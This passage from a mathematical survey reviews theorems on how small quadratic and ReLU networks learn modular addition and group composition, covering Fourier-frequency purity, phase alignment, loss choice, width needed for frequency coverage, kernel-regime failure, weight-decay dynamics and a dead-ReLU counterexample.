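- cross-entropy ≈ constant − Σ s(a + b) + Σ (mean score)
- half the squared loss ≈ constant − Σ s(a + b)

Raising all the scores together leaves cross-entropy unchanged but initially lowers squared loss, because the targets average 1/p and the scores start near 0. For a single neuron, the difference between the two losses is the mean of its output weights, w̄, times its total activation Σ σ(u(a) + v(b)). This difference depends on w only through its constant, zero-frequency part, so it vanishes if the output weights average to zero.

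For a quadratic neuron, the extra term under squared loss pushes w̄ upwards because squares are never negative. Once w̄ is positive, the term adds the same amount, 2p·w̄, to the growth rate of every wave in u and v, so it favours no frequency and shifts no phase. The term that selects frequencies and aligns phases is the same for both losses.

### How long the approximation lasts

The approximation fails much earlier for squared loss. Suppose the scores form a single cosine, x·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The gradient that makes x grow is proportional to 1 − x/2 for cross-entropy, up to smaller terms, and to 1 − px/2 for squared loss. It drops by 5% by x = 0.1 under cross-entropy and by x = 0.1/p under squared loss, which is 0.0009 for p = 113. This happens because the squared-loss target contains each cosine with an amplitude of only 2/p.

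For cross-entropy with quadratic activation, He and colleagues bound the error. In a network of M neurons, the highest and lowest scores on any input differ by at most

Δ = 8M · (largest output weight) · (largest input weight)²,

and no probability differs from 1/p by more than (e^Δ − 1)/p. One of their runs had 512 neurons and starting weights of at most 0.02. There Δ is 0.033, so every probability starts within about 3.3% of 1/p. If the weights triple, Δ rises to 0.88 and the bound allows errors of more than 100%. The true error is usually smaller, since neurons with different phases partly cancel. Still, the bound shows how width matters: to keep Δ fixed, the starting weights have to shrink like M^(−1/3).

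### One frequency in one neuron

In the same paper, He and colleagues assume quadratic activation, the full table, gradient flow, no weight decay and tiny starting weights. Both inputs share one list of weights. At a given frequency, let α be the amplitude of the input wave, β the amplitude of the output wave, and D = 2φ − χ the misalignment between the input phase φ and the output phase χ. Near zero output, these numbers obey

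- dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D
- dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D
- dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

(The main text of the paper prints a minus sign between 4β and α²/β. The appendix has the plus sign, which also follows from differentiating the average margin.)

The misalignment moves towards zero from either side. While it is below 90 degrees, both waves grow, and larger waves align faster. Above 90 degrees, both waves shrink slightly at first. For example, if they start with equal amplitudes and a misalignment of 135 degrees, the input wave falls to 87% of its starting size and the output wave to 94% before both begin to grow. The waves fail to align only if the misalignment starts at exactly 180 degrees, which has probability zero when the phases are random.

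Both α² − 2β² and α²β·sin D stay constant throughout, so sin D can fall only as α²β rises. Suppose both amplitudes start at κ and the misalignment starts at 90 degrees. By the time the misalignment reaches 1 degree, the output wave has grown 3.1-fold and the input wave 4.3-fold, for any κ. Starting with weights ten times smaller therefore makes the scores at this point a thousand times smaller. If κ is small enough, the phases align while the approximation still holds.

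He et al. derive two theorems from these equations for a special initialization in which each neuron has a single randomly chosen frequency, random phases, and amplitude κ in both lists.

The proof of their Theorem 5.2, on purity, tracks the approximation error and shows that all other frequencies remain negligible compared with κ as long as the weights stay within a constant factor of κ. The error can make these frequencies grow at a rate of order at most Mpκ⁵, and this stage of training lasts for a time of order 1/(pκ). They therefore reach at most order Mκ⁴, which is a small fraction of κ if κ is much smaller than M^(−1/3).

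In Theorem 5.3, He and colleagues prove that the phase misalignment falls below any given small tolerance in a time of order 1/(pκ). If the starting phases are uniformly random, the input phases stay uniformly random and each output phase ends at twice the input phase. The proof covers only the idealized equations, which drop the error terms.

These theorems assume that each neuron starts with a single frequency. They show that the neuron keeps that frequency early in training, but they do not explain how a neuron with mixed frequencies comes to have only one. They also do not explain full coverage of the frequencies, because the random choice of starting frequencies determines coverage before training begins.

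### The race between frequencies

Ordinary random weights contain every frequency at once. In the idealized equations each frequency evolves on its own, and its growth rate rises with its size, so its amplitude becomes infinite after a finite time. (In real training, growth slows down as the answers become correct.) For equal starting amplitudes κ, solving the equations gives these times:

| Starting misalignment | Time until the amplitude becomes infinite, in units of 1/(pκ) |
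|---|---|
| 0° | 0.62 |
| 45° | 0.65 |
| 90° | 0.75 |
| 135° | 1.03 |

The frequency whose amplitude diverges first dominates its neuron, because all the others are still finite at that moment. In Corollary 6.1, He and colleagues state this result. If all frequencies start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates with probability approaching one as p grows. It outgrows the others by any chosen factor within a time of order log p/(pκ). They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights determine which frequency dominates.

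The table also shows that the finishing times are close together, which is a weakness of this explanation. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and the two smallest misalignments are typically about 3 and 6 degrees. With equal amplitudes, the best-aligned frequency becomes ten times as large as the next only after growing roughly ten-thousandfold. By then the scores would have grown by a factor of about 10¹², so the approximation would still hold only if they started extremely small. Unequal amplitudes, which random weights normally have, separate the frequencies sooner. If two frequencies both start aligned and one is 5% larger, it becomes ten times as large as the other after growing about 145-fold, which is still far more growth than phase alignment needs.

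He et al. report that training with quadratic activation is often unstable because a few neurons with well-aligned starting phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. Once their scores are no longer small, the approximation fails for every neuron, including those that have barely begun to change.

### Any finite group

In their later paper on group composition, He and colleagues avoid runaway growth by keeping each neuron's three weight lists at length 1. The output is the average over all neurons, multiplied by a small constant a. They train with projected gradient flow, which removes the part of the gradient that would change a list's length. One frequency can then dominate because the others shrink, without the scores becoming large. The activation is quadratic, the two inputs have separate lists, and training uses the full table.

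Their Theorem 4.3 covers every finite group and almost every random start. As time goes to infinity, each neuron's weights converge to a single non-trivial irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate where the two differ. As in the margin proof, the coefficient matrices A, B and C of u, v and w in that representation all have rank one, and C is a positive multiple of AB. A is also a positive multiple of CB*, and B is a positive multiple of A*C, where a star marks the conjugate transpose. In a commutative group, these conditions reduce to phase alignment.

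He et al. examine every point where training could stop and show that those that are mixtures are unstable. Suppose a neuron for modular addition has aligned phases and splits its energy between two frequencies in proportions z and 1 − z. By the formula from the margin proof, its average margin is proportional to z^1.5 + (1 − z)^1.5. The gradient vanishes at an equal split, but the margin is lowest there, so any imbalance grows. He et al. find a similar escape direction for every mixture of representations and for every coefficient matrix of rank two or more. They then prove that the set of starting weights from which training would end at such a point has zero volume.

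Resting points with a negative average margin need a different argument. In every representation, the differences between the squared sizes of the three coefficient matrices are multiplied by the same factor over time, and this factor grows without limit if the average margin stays negative. But the differences must stay bounded, because the coefficients come from lists of length 1. Training could therefore reach such a point only if the differences were exactly zero at the start, which has probability zero.

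All of this concerns the approximate loss. For true cross-entropy, Proposition 4.2 bounds the squared distance between the exact and the approximate weights at time t by

a · (exp(K·a·√|G|·t/M) − 1), where K is a constant.

The approximate equations depend on time only through at/M, so a smaller a slows the process without changing its course. At any given stage, the exponential is fixed and the bound shrinks in proportion to a. With a small enough a, exact training therefore brings the neurons as close to single representations as desired. This does not prove that the neurons become exactly pure as t goes to infinity, because for fixed a the bound eventually becomes useless.

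He and colleagues tested the theorem on a non-commutative group with 21 elements, whose irreducible representations have dimensions 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. Four of these are not real, so the margin theorem for groups does not apply. The network reached perfect accuracy, and each of the 20 neurons displayed had its weights in one conjugate pair of representations. The second singular value of the coefficient matrices fell towards zero relative to the first, so the matrices approached rank one.

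### Which representation wins

Training and margin maximization produce neurons of the same form but can favor different representations. Among real representations, those of lower dimension allow a larger average margin. But on S4, whose representations have dimensions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, He and colleagues observed that more neurons learned the higher-dimensional representations during training.

The starting weights explain this. In a random list, a representation of dimension d accounts on average for d²/|G| of the squared length. For S4, that is 9/24 for each three-dimensional representation and 1/24 for the sign representation. Every pure, aligned state is a local maximum of the average margin, so a neuron that starts near one usually stays there even if another state has a larger margin. For non-commutative groups, no theorem yet gives the proportion of neurons that end up at each representation.

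Theorem 5.1 covers commutative groups in which no non-trivial representation is its own conjugate, which for modular addition means that p is odd. It assumes shared input weights and random starting lists of length 1. Under these conditions, each non-trivial frequency wins with equal probability, and the winner's phase is uniformly random and independent of the frequency. The probabilities are equal because exchanging two frequencies changes neither the distribution of the starting weights nor the formula for the average margin.

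The proof therefore does not need a rule for predicting which frequency wins, and no complete rule exists. Corollary 6.1 of the earlier paper covers the case of equal amplitudes. Theorem 5.3 of the later paper shows that when all phases start aligned, the frequency with the largest starting amplitude wins.

Theorem 5.1 also shows that an infinitely wide network of this kind gives the right answer on every input. He and colleagues then reduce the loss in a second stage of training, which freezes the three lists and changes only the factor a, assumed in the proof to be the same for all neurons. This factor grows at least logarithmically with time, and the loss falls below any ε after a time of order |G|/ε. Freezing the lists avoids the hard part of ordinary training, when the scores are no longer small but some answers are still wrong. Neither these theorems nor Lyu and Li's result covers that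 period.

### Smooth activations and weight decay

The results so far assume a squaring activation and no weight decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* relaxes both assumptions for modular addition. Its activation can be any function that is smooth near zero and has the expansion

σ(x) = c₁x + (c₂/2)x² + smaller terms, with c₂ not equal to zero.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, qualifies because near zero it is roughly x/2 + 0.4x². On the full table, the linear part drops out of the leading gradient because it is purely additive. The x² part remains, so to leading order the network trains like one with a quadratic activation. An activation with c₂ = 0, such as tanh, has no x² term.

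With weight decay of strength λ, the Fourier coefficients of a neuron at each nonzero frequency follow

- dû/dt = C·ŵ·conj(v̂) − λû
- dv̂/dt = C·ŵ·conj(û) − λv̂
- dŵ/dt = C·û·v̂ − λŵ

where C is proportional to c₂ and conj stands for the complex conjugate. The paper's Proposition 2 takes C to be positive. If C is negative, the same argument applies to −w, and the output phase ends half a turn away from the sum of the input phases.

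A change of variables removes the decay terms. Multiply each coefficient by exp(λt) and replace the time t by

τ = (C/λ) · (1 − exp(−λt)).

In these variables the equations have the same form as without decay, but τ can never exceed C/λ. Let τ* be the value of τ at which a frequency's amplitude would become infinite without decay. A frequency survives if its τ* is below C/λ, and the one with the smallest τ* dominates its neuron. If every frequency in a neuron has a τ* above C/λ, the whole neuron decays to zero. Weight decay thus sets a threshold for survival without changing the order of the τ* values.

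With cross-entropy averaged over the table, an aligned neuron with the same amplitude m in all three lists grows when m > 2pλ/c₂. For GELU and λ = 10⁻⁴, the threshold is 0.0018 at p = 7 and 0.028 at p = 113. The paper's main runs used p = 113 and random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.022, which gives each wave a typical amplitude of 0.004. Under plain gradient flow with this λ, nearly all the neurons would therefore fade to zero. The runs used Adam, whose rescaled steps invalidate the numerical threshold, but neurons still separated into growing and fading ones.

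A small test followed the assumptions more closely. It used the full table for p = 7, 50 GELU neurons and ordinary gradient descent with λ = 10⁻⁴. The simplified equations and the exact training started from the same weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of these the two methods agreed on which one. With three possible frequencies, chance agreement would be about a third. The test supports the predicted dominant frequencies in a very small network, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* does not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

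ReLU falls outside this theory because of its kink at zero. A smooth activation is approximately quadratic near zero, so small weights make its higher-order terms negligible. ReLU has the same shape at every scale, so shrinking its inputs leaves the kink as sharp as before. Cross-entropy still reduces to the average margin when the scores are small, and the neurons still separate. But the frequencies within a neuron keep influencing each other, which also prevents the margin proof from covering ReLU. For this case, He and colleagues analyse only a single gradient update on single-frequency weights.

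### How many neurons it takes to cover every frequency

The purity and alignment results apply to each neuron separately, so they hold at any width. Even a single neuron will end up with one frequency and aligned phases. Covering every frequency does depend on width. Each neuron's frequency is random and independent of the others', so some frequencies will be missing from a narrow network.

Estimating the required width is the coupon collector's problem of finding how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set. With n equally likely frequencies, it takes an average of n·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) draws. For p = 113, n is 56 and the average is about 258. The margin theorem requires 4(p − 1) = 448 neurons.

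| Neurons (p = 113) | Average number of missing frequencies | Chance that none is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 20.4 | practically 0 |
| 128 | 5.6 | under 1% |
| 258 | 0.54 | 58% |
| 390 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 448 | 0.02 | 98% |

Random coverage takes fewer neurons on average than the margin theorem's width of 8n only for primes p below about 3,350, because the average number it takes grows like n·ln n.

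A network that covers every frequency by chance can still have a margin well below the maximum. The 448 neurons of the margin theorem can be arranged so that the unwanted terms cancel exactly and all frequencies carry equal weight. If 448 neurons instead draw their frequencies at random, each frequency gets 8 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so some will get only two or three. At those frequencies, random phases cancel the unwanted terms poorly.

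The second stage of He and colleagues' two-stage procedure needs a width of order log(|G|³/δ) to succeed with probability 1 − δ, with a constant that depends on the margin of the infinitely wide network. This logarithm increases far more slowly than n·ln n as the group grows, so a large network can answer every question correctly while many frequencies are still absent.

Weight decay raises the width needed for coverage because neurons that fade out cover no frequency. If half of them fade out, covering all 56 frequencies takes about 516 neurons on average instead of 258. In non-commutative groups, the rarest representation determines the width needed. If a fraction q of the neurons learn it, it takes 1/q neurons on average for it to appear once. No theorem gives q, so the width needed for full coverage is unknown.

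## Theorems for squared loss and for training on part of the table

Unlike cross-entropy, squared loss can reach zero with finite weights, so algebra can find exact solutions without following training at all.

### An explicit solution

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for the weights of a quadratic network that adds modulo p. A neuron with frequency k has the lists

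u(a) = cos(2πka/p + φ), v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + ψ), w(c) = cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ),

where φ and ψ are random and differ from neuron to neuron. A network with more neurons than frequencies uses each frequency several times, with different phases.

The useful terms of N such neurons add N/2 to the correct answer's score, while the unwanted terms add up to only about √N because their phases are random. With 400 neurons, the useful terms add 200, against a typical disturbance of 20. The solution is approximate and improves as the network gets wider. It also covers some other tasks, such as a² + b² modulo p, for which a² replaces a and b² replaces b in the input lists.

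The formula shows that a Fourier solution exists, but not that training finds it. The memorising network fits the table just as well. Proving that training finds the Fourier solution would require tracking the weights from their random start or ruling out every alternative, and Gromov does neither.

The evidence comes from trained networks. In Gromov's, including some trained without any regularizer, the phase error φ + ψ − χ clustered around zero, although the neurons kept some energy at other frequencies. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar resemblance for sums of four numbers modulo 11. Gromov's networks also reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) disagree that gradient descent finds Gromov's solution,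 writing that this did not match their experience. Part of the disagreement may be about how close a match has to be, since trained networks can share the formula's frequencies and alignment but not its random phases.

### Splitting the loss by frequency

In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) found solutions that are exact at finite width. The theory covers all commutative groups and assumes quadratic activation and training on the full table. It uses squared loss after subtracting the mean score over all answers. When scores are small, squared loss and cross-entropy differ in only one way, and this subtraction removes that difference.

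For modular addition, let

S(j, l, k) = Σᵢ ûᵢ(j)·v̂ᵢ(l)·ŵᵢ(−k), summed over all neurons i.

With suitable scaling, the average loss over the table is

(p − 1)/p + (1/p)·Σ ℓₖ, with k running over the nonzero frequencies,

where

ℓₖ = −2S(k, k, k) + Σ |S(j, l, k)|² + Qₖ, with the sum running over all j and l.

Qₖ is never negative and contains the contributions of u(a)² and v(b)². The terms −2S(k, k, k) reward the average margin, up to scale, and all other terms penalize scores that differ from the target. The loss is zero exactly when S(k, k, k) = 1 for every nonzero k, and every other S with k nonzero and every Qₖ are zero.

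This separation is weaker than the one for small scores. Each ℓₖ depends on the output weights only at frequency k but on the input weights at all frequencies, so changing one neuron's input list can affect every part of the loss.

The conditions imply full coverage, because S(k, k, k) can equal 1 only if some neuron has energy at frequency k. They do not imply purity, because the memorising network (which needs p² neurons in Tian's version) also satisfies them all, and each of its neurons contains every frequency.

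### Combining partial solutions

Tian builds exact solutions from small groups of neurons that each remove some of the unwanted terms. Two operations combine such groups:

- Adding two groups means placing them side by side. Their S values add.
- Multiplying two groups means creating one neuron for every pair of neurons, one from each group, and multiplying their Fourier coefficients. The S values multiply, because a sum over all pairs of products is the product of the two sums. The same holds for the sums that make up Qₖ.

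If a sum is zero in either group, it is zero in the product. The product keeps the useful term as long as both groups have one.

For a single frequency, multiplying coefficients adds their phases. The first group has three neurons, with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, and the output phases are aligned. The group's unwanted terms cancel except for those in 2a − c and 2b − c, which also cause secondary peaks in networks with shared input weights. The second group has two neurons with all phases zero, and one of them has the signs of v and w reversed. Like the pairs in the memorising network, these two neurons cancel every term that comes from the squares. The product of the two groups has six neurons, and the only remaining term is 3cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

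Six neurons per frequency, 3(p − 1) in total, give an exact solution. The same arrangement reaches the largest margin. Tian also proves that one or two neurons per frequency are too few.

### Four neurons and a mixed output

Four neurons at one frequency almost suffice. With input phases (0, 0), (90, 270), (0, 270) and (90, 180) degrees and aligned outputs, they add up to

2cos(ω(a+b−c)) + 2√2·cos(ωc − 45°), where ω = 2πk/p.

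The second term does not depend on the inputs, so it is a fixed preference for some answers over others, and other neurons can cancel it. In Tian's solution, one frequency has six neurons and every other frequency has four, for a total of 2p. The six neurons have extra waves in their output lists, one for each of the other frequencies, which cancel the fixed preferences.

This exact solution therefore contains neurons that are far from pure. If all frequencies contribute equally to the scores, each extra wave has about 0.71 times the amplitude of the neuron's own wave, and so half its energy. For p = 127 there are 62 extra waves, so the dominant-frequency share of these six output lists is 1/32, or about 3%. Their input lists are still perfect cosines. Tian observed such extra waves in a trained network for p = 7.

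Weight decay helps select among the solutions. Suppose q neurons of equal size contribute to each frequency. For S(k, k, k) to equal 1, every coefficient must have size q^(−1/3), so the sum of squared weights per frequency is proportional to q^(1/3).

| Solution for p = 127 | Neurons contributing to each frequency | Relative squared weight |
|---|---|---|
| Four neurons per frequency, before cancellation | 4 | 1.59 |
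| Six neurons per frequency | 6 | 1.82 |
| Memorising network | 16,129 | 25.3 |

The memorising network needs about 14 times as much squared weight as the solution with six neurons per frequency. Using four neurons per frequency reduces the squared weight by another 13%, but the extra output waves have a drawback that is easier to offset when there are many frequencies.

These comparisons concern finished networks. Tian proves a more limited result about training. If an exact solution is the product of a smaller exact solution and another group, a path of zero loss connects it to the smaller solution, which has less squared weight. Tian leaves open whether such a path leads from the memorising network to a Fourier solution. A separate theorem about random Gaussian weights shows that, as the number of neurons goes to infinity, the sums S change independently of one another at the start of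 training. The theorem does not cover later training and leaves Qₖ out of the loss.

Tian then trained networks with 512 neurons for p = 23, 71 and 127, using Adam, weight decay and 90% of the table. For each frequency, Tian counted the neurons with noticeable energy, searched for a way to write them as a product of two groups, and accepted a match if both factors were within about 10% of a predicted form. About 95% of the groups of four or six neurons could be written as a product, and nearly all of those had the predicted factors. Of the groups that could be written as a product, 47% had four neurons for p = 23 and 83% did for p = 127. The agreement is striking because the theory assumes the full table, but the 10% tolerance means that it does not show exact purity.

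### Learning one frequency after another

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, analyze the training dynamics under squared loss. They approximate gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights by alternating between two steps. In one, each neuron that is still small turns towards the direction that best matches the remaining error. In the other, a neuron that has grown large joins the active neurons, which together minimize the loss.

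Kunin and colleagues' analysis of modular addition assumes quadratic activation, the full table and inputs with their mean removed. It also lets a whole group of neurons with the same frequency become active at once. Their proof that the alternating procedure agrees with gradient flow covers only a much simpler linear model, so for modular addition the procedure remains an approximation.

At the start, the best direction for a small neuron is a single frequency with aligned phases, as in the margin theorem. Once at least six such neurons are active, they can remove all the error at their frequency. The remaining neurons then train on the same problem without that frequency. Aligned neurons at a single weaker frequency are also local maxima, and some neurons can settle there, so Kunin and colleagues' statement that the best direction is the only local maximum cannot be right.

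Each number a is encoded as a list x shifted by a places. When some frequencies of x are stronger than others, the theory predicts that the network learns them from strongest to weakest, with a sudden drop in the loss for each. A simulation with p = 20, 18 neurons and three frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5 followed this order closely. The theory predicts no order for one-hot inputs, because none of their frequencies is stronger than the others.

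### Why early training fails on unseen pairs

The theorems so far in this section assume training on the full table. When some pairs are left out, a network can fit its training pairs and still fail on the rest. Mohamadi and colleagues prove separate results about why the network fails on the held-out pairs early in training and how it later succeeds on them.

The network is quadratic and is trained on two versions of the task. In the regression version, it receives a triple (a, b, c) and must output p if c is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. This version uses squared loss and has p³ possible examples. The classification version is the usual one, with cross-entropy loss and p² possible input pairs.

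With ordinary starting weights, early training barely changes the network's features, and the network behaves like a kernel method. A kernel method uses a measure of similarity K(x, x′) between inputs that is fixed before any answers are used. After training on x₁ to xₙ, its prediction for x is a weighted sum of the similarities K(x, xᵢ). For a neural network, K measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another.

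With one-hot inputs and independent random weights, the numbers 0 to p − 1 have no natural order, so separately renaming the values of a, b and c does not change how hard the task is. A kernel method that learns the real addition table must therefore learn every scrambled version equally well. But its predictions after n examples are combinations of n fixed functions, which cannot approximate so many different tables unless n is very large.

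Theorem 3.4 gives a precise bound for regression. With fewer than Cp³ training triples, for some constant C, the expected squared error is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. The symmetry alone does not cause the failure. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent has the same symmetry throughout training, yet it can succeed later because its features adapt to the answers.

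### Small weights and fewer examples

The second result uses the max norm, the largest absolute value of any weight. It concerns networks with at least 8p neurons that have zero training loss and a max norm within a constant factor of the smallest possible. With high probability over the choice of n training triples, the squared error of such a network on all triples, relative to always predicting zero, is at most of order

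(p²/n) · log³ n.

It becomes small once n is somewhat larger than p², or about 1/p of all triples. The proof works by showing that a bound on the weights limits the variety of functions the network can compute.

For classification, the proof in *Why Do You Grok?* also takes the margin into account. The error rate on all pairs is at most the fraction of training pairs with a margin below γ, plus a term of order

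√(p/n) · (h²r³/γ)^(1/3),

where h is the width, r bounds the weights and the formula leaves out logarithms. The network constructed for the margin theorem has h = 4(p − 1), r = 1 and a margin of 2p. For these values the term is of order p^(5/6)/√n, so it becomes small when n is well above p^(5/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a fraction p^(−1/3) of the table, or 21% for p = 113. Kernel methods need a fixed fraction however large p becomes. Experiments with p between 113 and 613 were consistent with the exponent 5/3.

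Both bounds hold for any network with small enough weights, whatever its frequencies, so neither shows that a network learns particular features. They also do not prove that training finds a network with such small weights. Mohamadi and colleagues chose the max norm because of an earlier result that AdamW can converge only to stationary points of an optimization problem that limits this norm. In their regression experiments, an explicit max-norm penalty produced networks that generalized, and the networks' largest weight did not grow with p.

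### Why weight decay leaves an error

These theorems describe the kernel stage and the finished network, but not the transition between them. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* by Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), Tian's *Provable scaling laws of feature emergence from learning dynamics of grokking* (2026) divides training into three stages, in which the features first stay almost fixed, then develop independently, and finally interact. Pracher and colleagues identify weight decay as what could drive the features to change after the network already fits its training data.

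Let θ be the list of all weights, f the outputs on the training examples, y the targets and e = f − y the errors. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, so that K = JJᵀ is the network's kernel. With squared loss, weight decay of strength λ and a suitable unit of time, gradient flow gives

dθ/dt = −Jᵀe − λθ.

The targets are fixed, so the errors change at the rate

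de/dt = J · dθ/dt = −Ke − λJθ.

Now suppose the network has homogeneity degree D, so that multiplying all weights by s multiplies the outputs by s^D. Differentiating with respect to s at s = 1 gives Jθ = Df = D(e + y). Substituting this yields

de/dt = −(K + DλI)e − Dλy, where I is the identity matrix.

This equation is exact for any training set, even while K changes. It applies to the quadratic network with D = 3. It also applies to the bias-free ReLU network with D = 2, except at the moments when a neuron switches on or off for some example.

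If K stays constant, the errors settle where the right-hand side is zero:

e* = −Dλ(K + DλI)⁻¹y.

Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue Λ, the outputs therefore fall short of the target by the fraction

Dλ / (Λ + Dλ).

In one of Pracher and colleagues' ReLU runs, with p = 97, Dλ was about 5.8. A direction with Λ = 58 would then fall 9% short of its target, and one with Λ = 5.8 would fall 50% short. A network can still answer every training question correctly despite such errors, because its answer depends only on the order of the scores.

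If the kernel K were constant and had only positive eigenvalues, training without weight decay would reduce the errors to zero, and the weights would stop changing. Weight decay leaves some error, which keeps contributing to the gradient. Relative to the target, this error is largest in directions that the current features represent poorly. The resulting weight updates also change K, so the assumption that K is constant can hold only for a limited time after fitting.

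### Whether the remaining error makes features grow

The exact equation does not determine in which direction K changes. To find out, Pracher and colleagues follow a single Fourier direction of the target in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Let y > 0 now be the target's size in this direction, e the error there and Λ the strength of the kernel. Their approximation is

- de/dt ≈ −(Λ + 2λ)e − 2λy
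- dΛ/dt ≈ −a·e − 2λΛ

The number a measures whether changing the weights to raise the output in this direction also strengthens the kernel there. Pracher and colleagues assume that a is positive and changes slowly. After fitting, the output falls short of the target and e is negative, so the error strengthens the kernel if a is positive and weakens it if a is negative. Neither homogeneity nor the symmetry of addition determines the sign of a. The main support for the assumption is that the Fourier structure in trained networks grows.

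For quadratic activation, a short calculation supports the assumption in the simplest case. The useful output of an aligned single-frequency neuron is proportional to the product of its three amplitudes, and increasing any of them raises both the output and the kernel strength. For ReLU, the positive sign remains an assumption.

With a constant, the two equations have one stable resting point with non-negative Λ:

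Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay).

The kernel strength decays to zero for directions absent from the target, where y = 0, and stays positive for the others. When λ is small, Λ* is close to √(ay) and hardly depends on λ, but reaching it takes time proportional to 1/λ. Weak decay therefore delays feature growth, while very strong decay lowers the level features can reach.

The approximation also assumes that other directions barely interfere. Pracher and colleagues made this more plausible in their large grid of runs for p = 23 by training on all pairs whose difference a − b lies in a chosen set of 16 values. Adding the same number to a and b maps this training set to itself, so the products that make up the target stay orthogonal for different frequencies k and l. A random selection of pairs guarantees neither property. Even with the chosen set, frequency k can still interfere with mismatched products,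 such as k + 1 in a and k − 1 in b.

The timing of generalization in these runs agrees with the theory, but Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with fixed features can show the same dependence on weight decay. A more direct test used 40 pairs of ReLU networks for p = 97, with the same starting weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pushed its kernel towards that of an already trained network. These networks reached 50% accuracy on unseen questions after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Better early features therefore shortened the delay, as the theory predicts. But the penalty changed many frequencies at once, so the experiment does not test the single-direction equations on their own.

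Even if the approximation holds, it describes only the kernel of the whole network. Neurons that each combine several frequencies can together produce a kernel with strong Fourier directions, so the theory does not imply that each neuron has a single frequency.

### Where squared loss matters

The result that a network at zero loss uses every frequency depends on squared loss. The target in squared loss contains every frequency with equal strength, so a missing frequency leaves an error that scaling can't remove. With cross-entropy, a network with a single frequency can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. Because squared loss penalizes any deviation from the target, even when the answer is right, the fixed preferences left by groups of four neurons must also cancel.

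The residual formula also needs squared loss, because it relies on the gradient with respect to the outputs being the error itself. This makes the equation for e linear when K is constant. With cross-entropy, a network whose weights have stopped changing under weight decay also has a nonzero gradient from the data, which balances the decay. But that gradient depends on the scores through the probabilities, and no equally simple formula describes it.

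Single-frequency neurons and phase alignment do not depend on squared loss in this way, because they come from the average margin, which governs early training under both losses. In Kunin and colleagues' analysis, squared loss mainly makes the calculation easier to continue once some neurons have become large, because the errors at different frequencies then separate. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that kernel methods fail on both versions of the task, so that failure is not specific to squared loss either. They also prove that, in both versions, small weights allow generalization from a fraction of the examples that shrinks as p grows. The rates, 1/p and p^(−1/3), are not directly comparable because one is a fraction of triples and the other is a fraction of pairs.

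## What has been proved for ReLU and other activations

Under the simplified training equations, quadratic neurons reach a single frequency from almost every start. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Gautam Neelakantan Memana proves that a single ReLU neuron trained under the same equations from random starting weights has a positive probability of never doing so.

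### A ReLU neuron that stops learning

The network has one neuron and trains on the full table for a prime p of at least 5, with cross-entropy averaged over the table, gradient flow and no weight decay. (For p = 3 there is only one non-constant frequency, so every neuron is pure whatever happens.) Memana chooses starting weights for which the neuron is active on only one input pair, 0 + 0:

- u(0) = v(0) = ε/2, and all other entries of u and v are −B, with B > ε/2
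- w(0) = −A, and all other entries of w are 0

ReLU outputs zero for every other pair, so only the pair (0, 0) affects the weights. The correct answer to 0 + 0 is 0, but the neuron gives it the lowest score because w(0) is negative. Raising w(0) and reducing the neuron's activation both lower the loss, and gradient flow does both at once.

Let s = u(0) + v(0) be the activation, let g be the gap between the other output weights and w(0), and let π be the probability of the correct answer. Then

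- ds/dt = −(2/p²) · (1 − π) · g
- dg/dt = −(1/(p(p − 1))) · (1 − π) · s

Both quantities shrink, and the outcome depends on which reaches zero first. If g did, the neuron would start to favour the correct answer and its activation would grow again. But dividing one equation by the other shows that

g² − (p/(2(p − 1))) · s²

stays constant. If A² is larger than ε²p/(2(p − 1)), this constant is positive, so g can never reach zero, and s falls to zero in a finite time. The neuron is then inactive on every input. It receives no gradient, and its weights stop changing. Researchers call such a neuron dead.

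For example, let p = 7 and A = B = ε = 1. The constant is 1 − 7/12 = 0.417, and the neuron dies before t = 45. At that point, u and v are both (0, −1, …, −1), and w is (−0.70, −0.05, …, −0.05). Each vector is constant except at index 0, so every nonzero frequency has an equal share, 2/(p − 1), of the non-constant energy. For p = 113, that share is 1/56.

Every start in a small region around the chosen one also ends with a dead neuron of mixed frequencies, because the conditions on the weights are strict inequalities and s reaches zero at a nonzero speed. Gaussian starting weights fall in that region with positive probability.

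This probability is tiny for large p. If exactly one pair is active, at least one of the lists u and v has at most one positive entry. With independent random signs, the chance of getting such a list is at most 2(p + 1)/2^p, which is 12.5% for p = 7 and about 2 × 10⁻³² for p = 113. The counterexample rules out a theorem about almost every start, but it does not show that ReLU neurons often fail in this way.

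### Stronger versions

ReLU has no derivative at zero, and the argument above sets it to 0 there. In an appendix developed with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, Memana removes this choice. For a whole region of starting weights, the neuron dies whichever slopes between 0 and 1 the dynamics use at the kink. The appendix also covers two related cases:

- Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size. If the starting activation is small enough, a single step makes the neuron inactive on every input.
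- Smoothed versions of ReLU that are still exactly zero for negative inputs. The weights converge to a finite limit with mixed frequencies.

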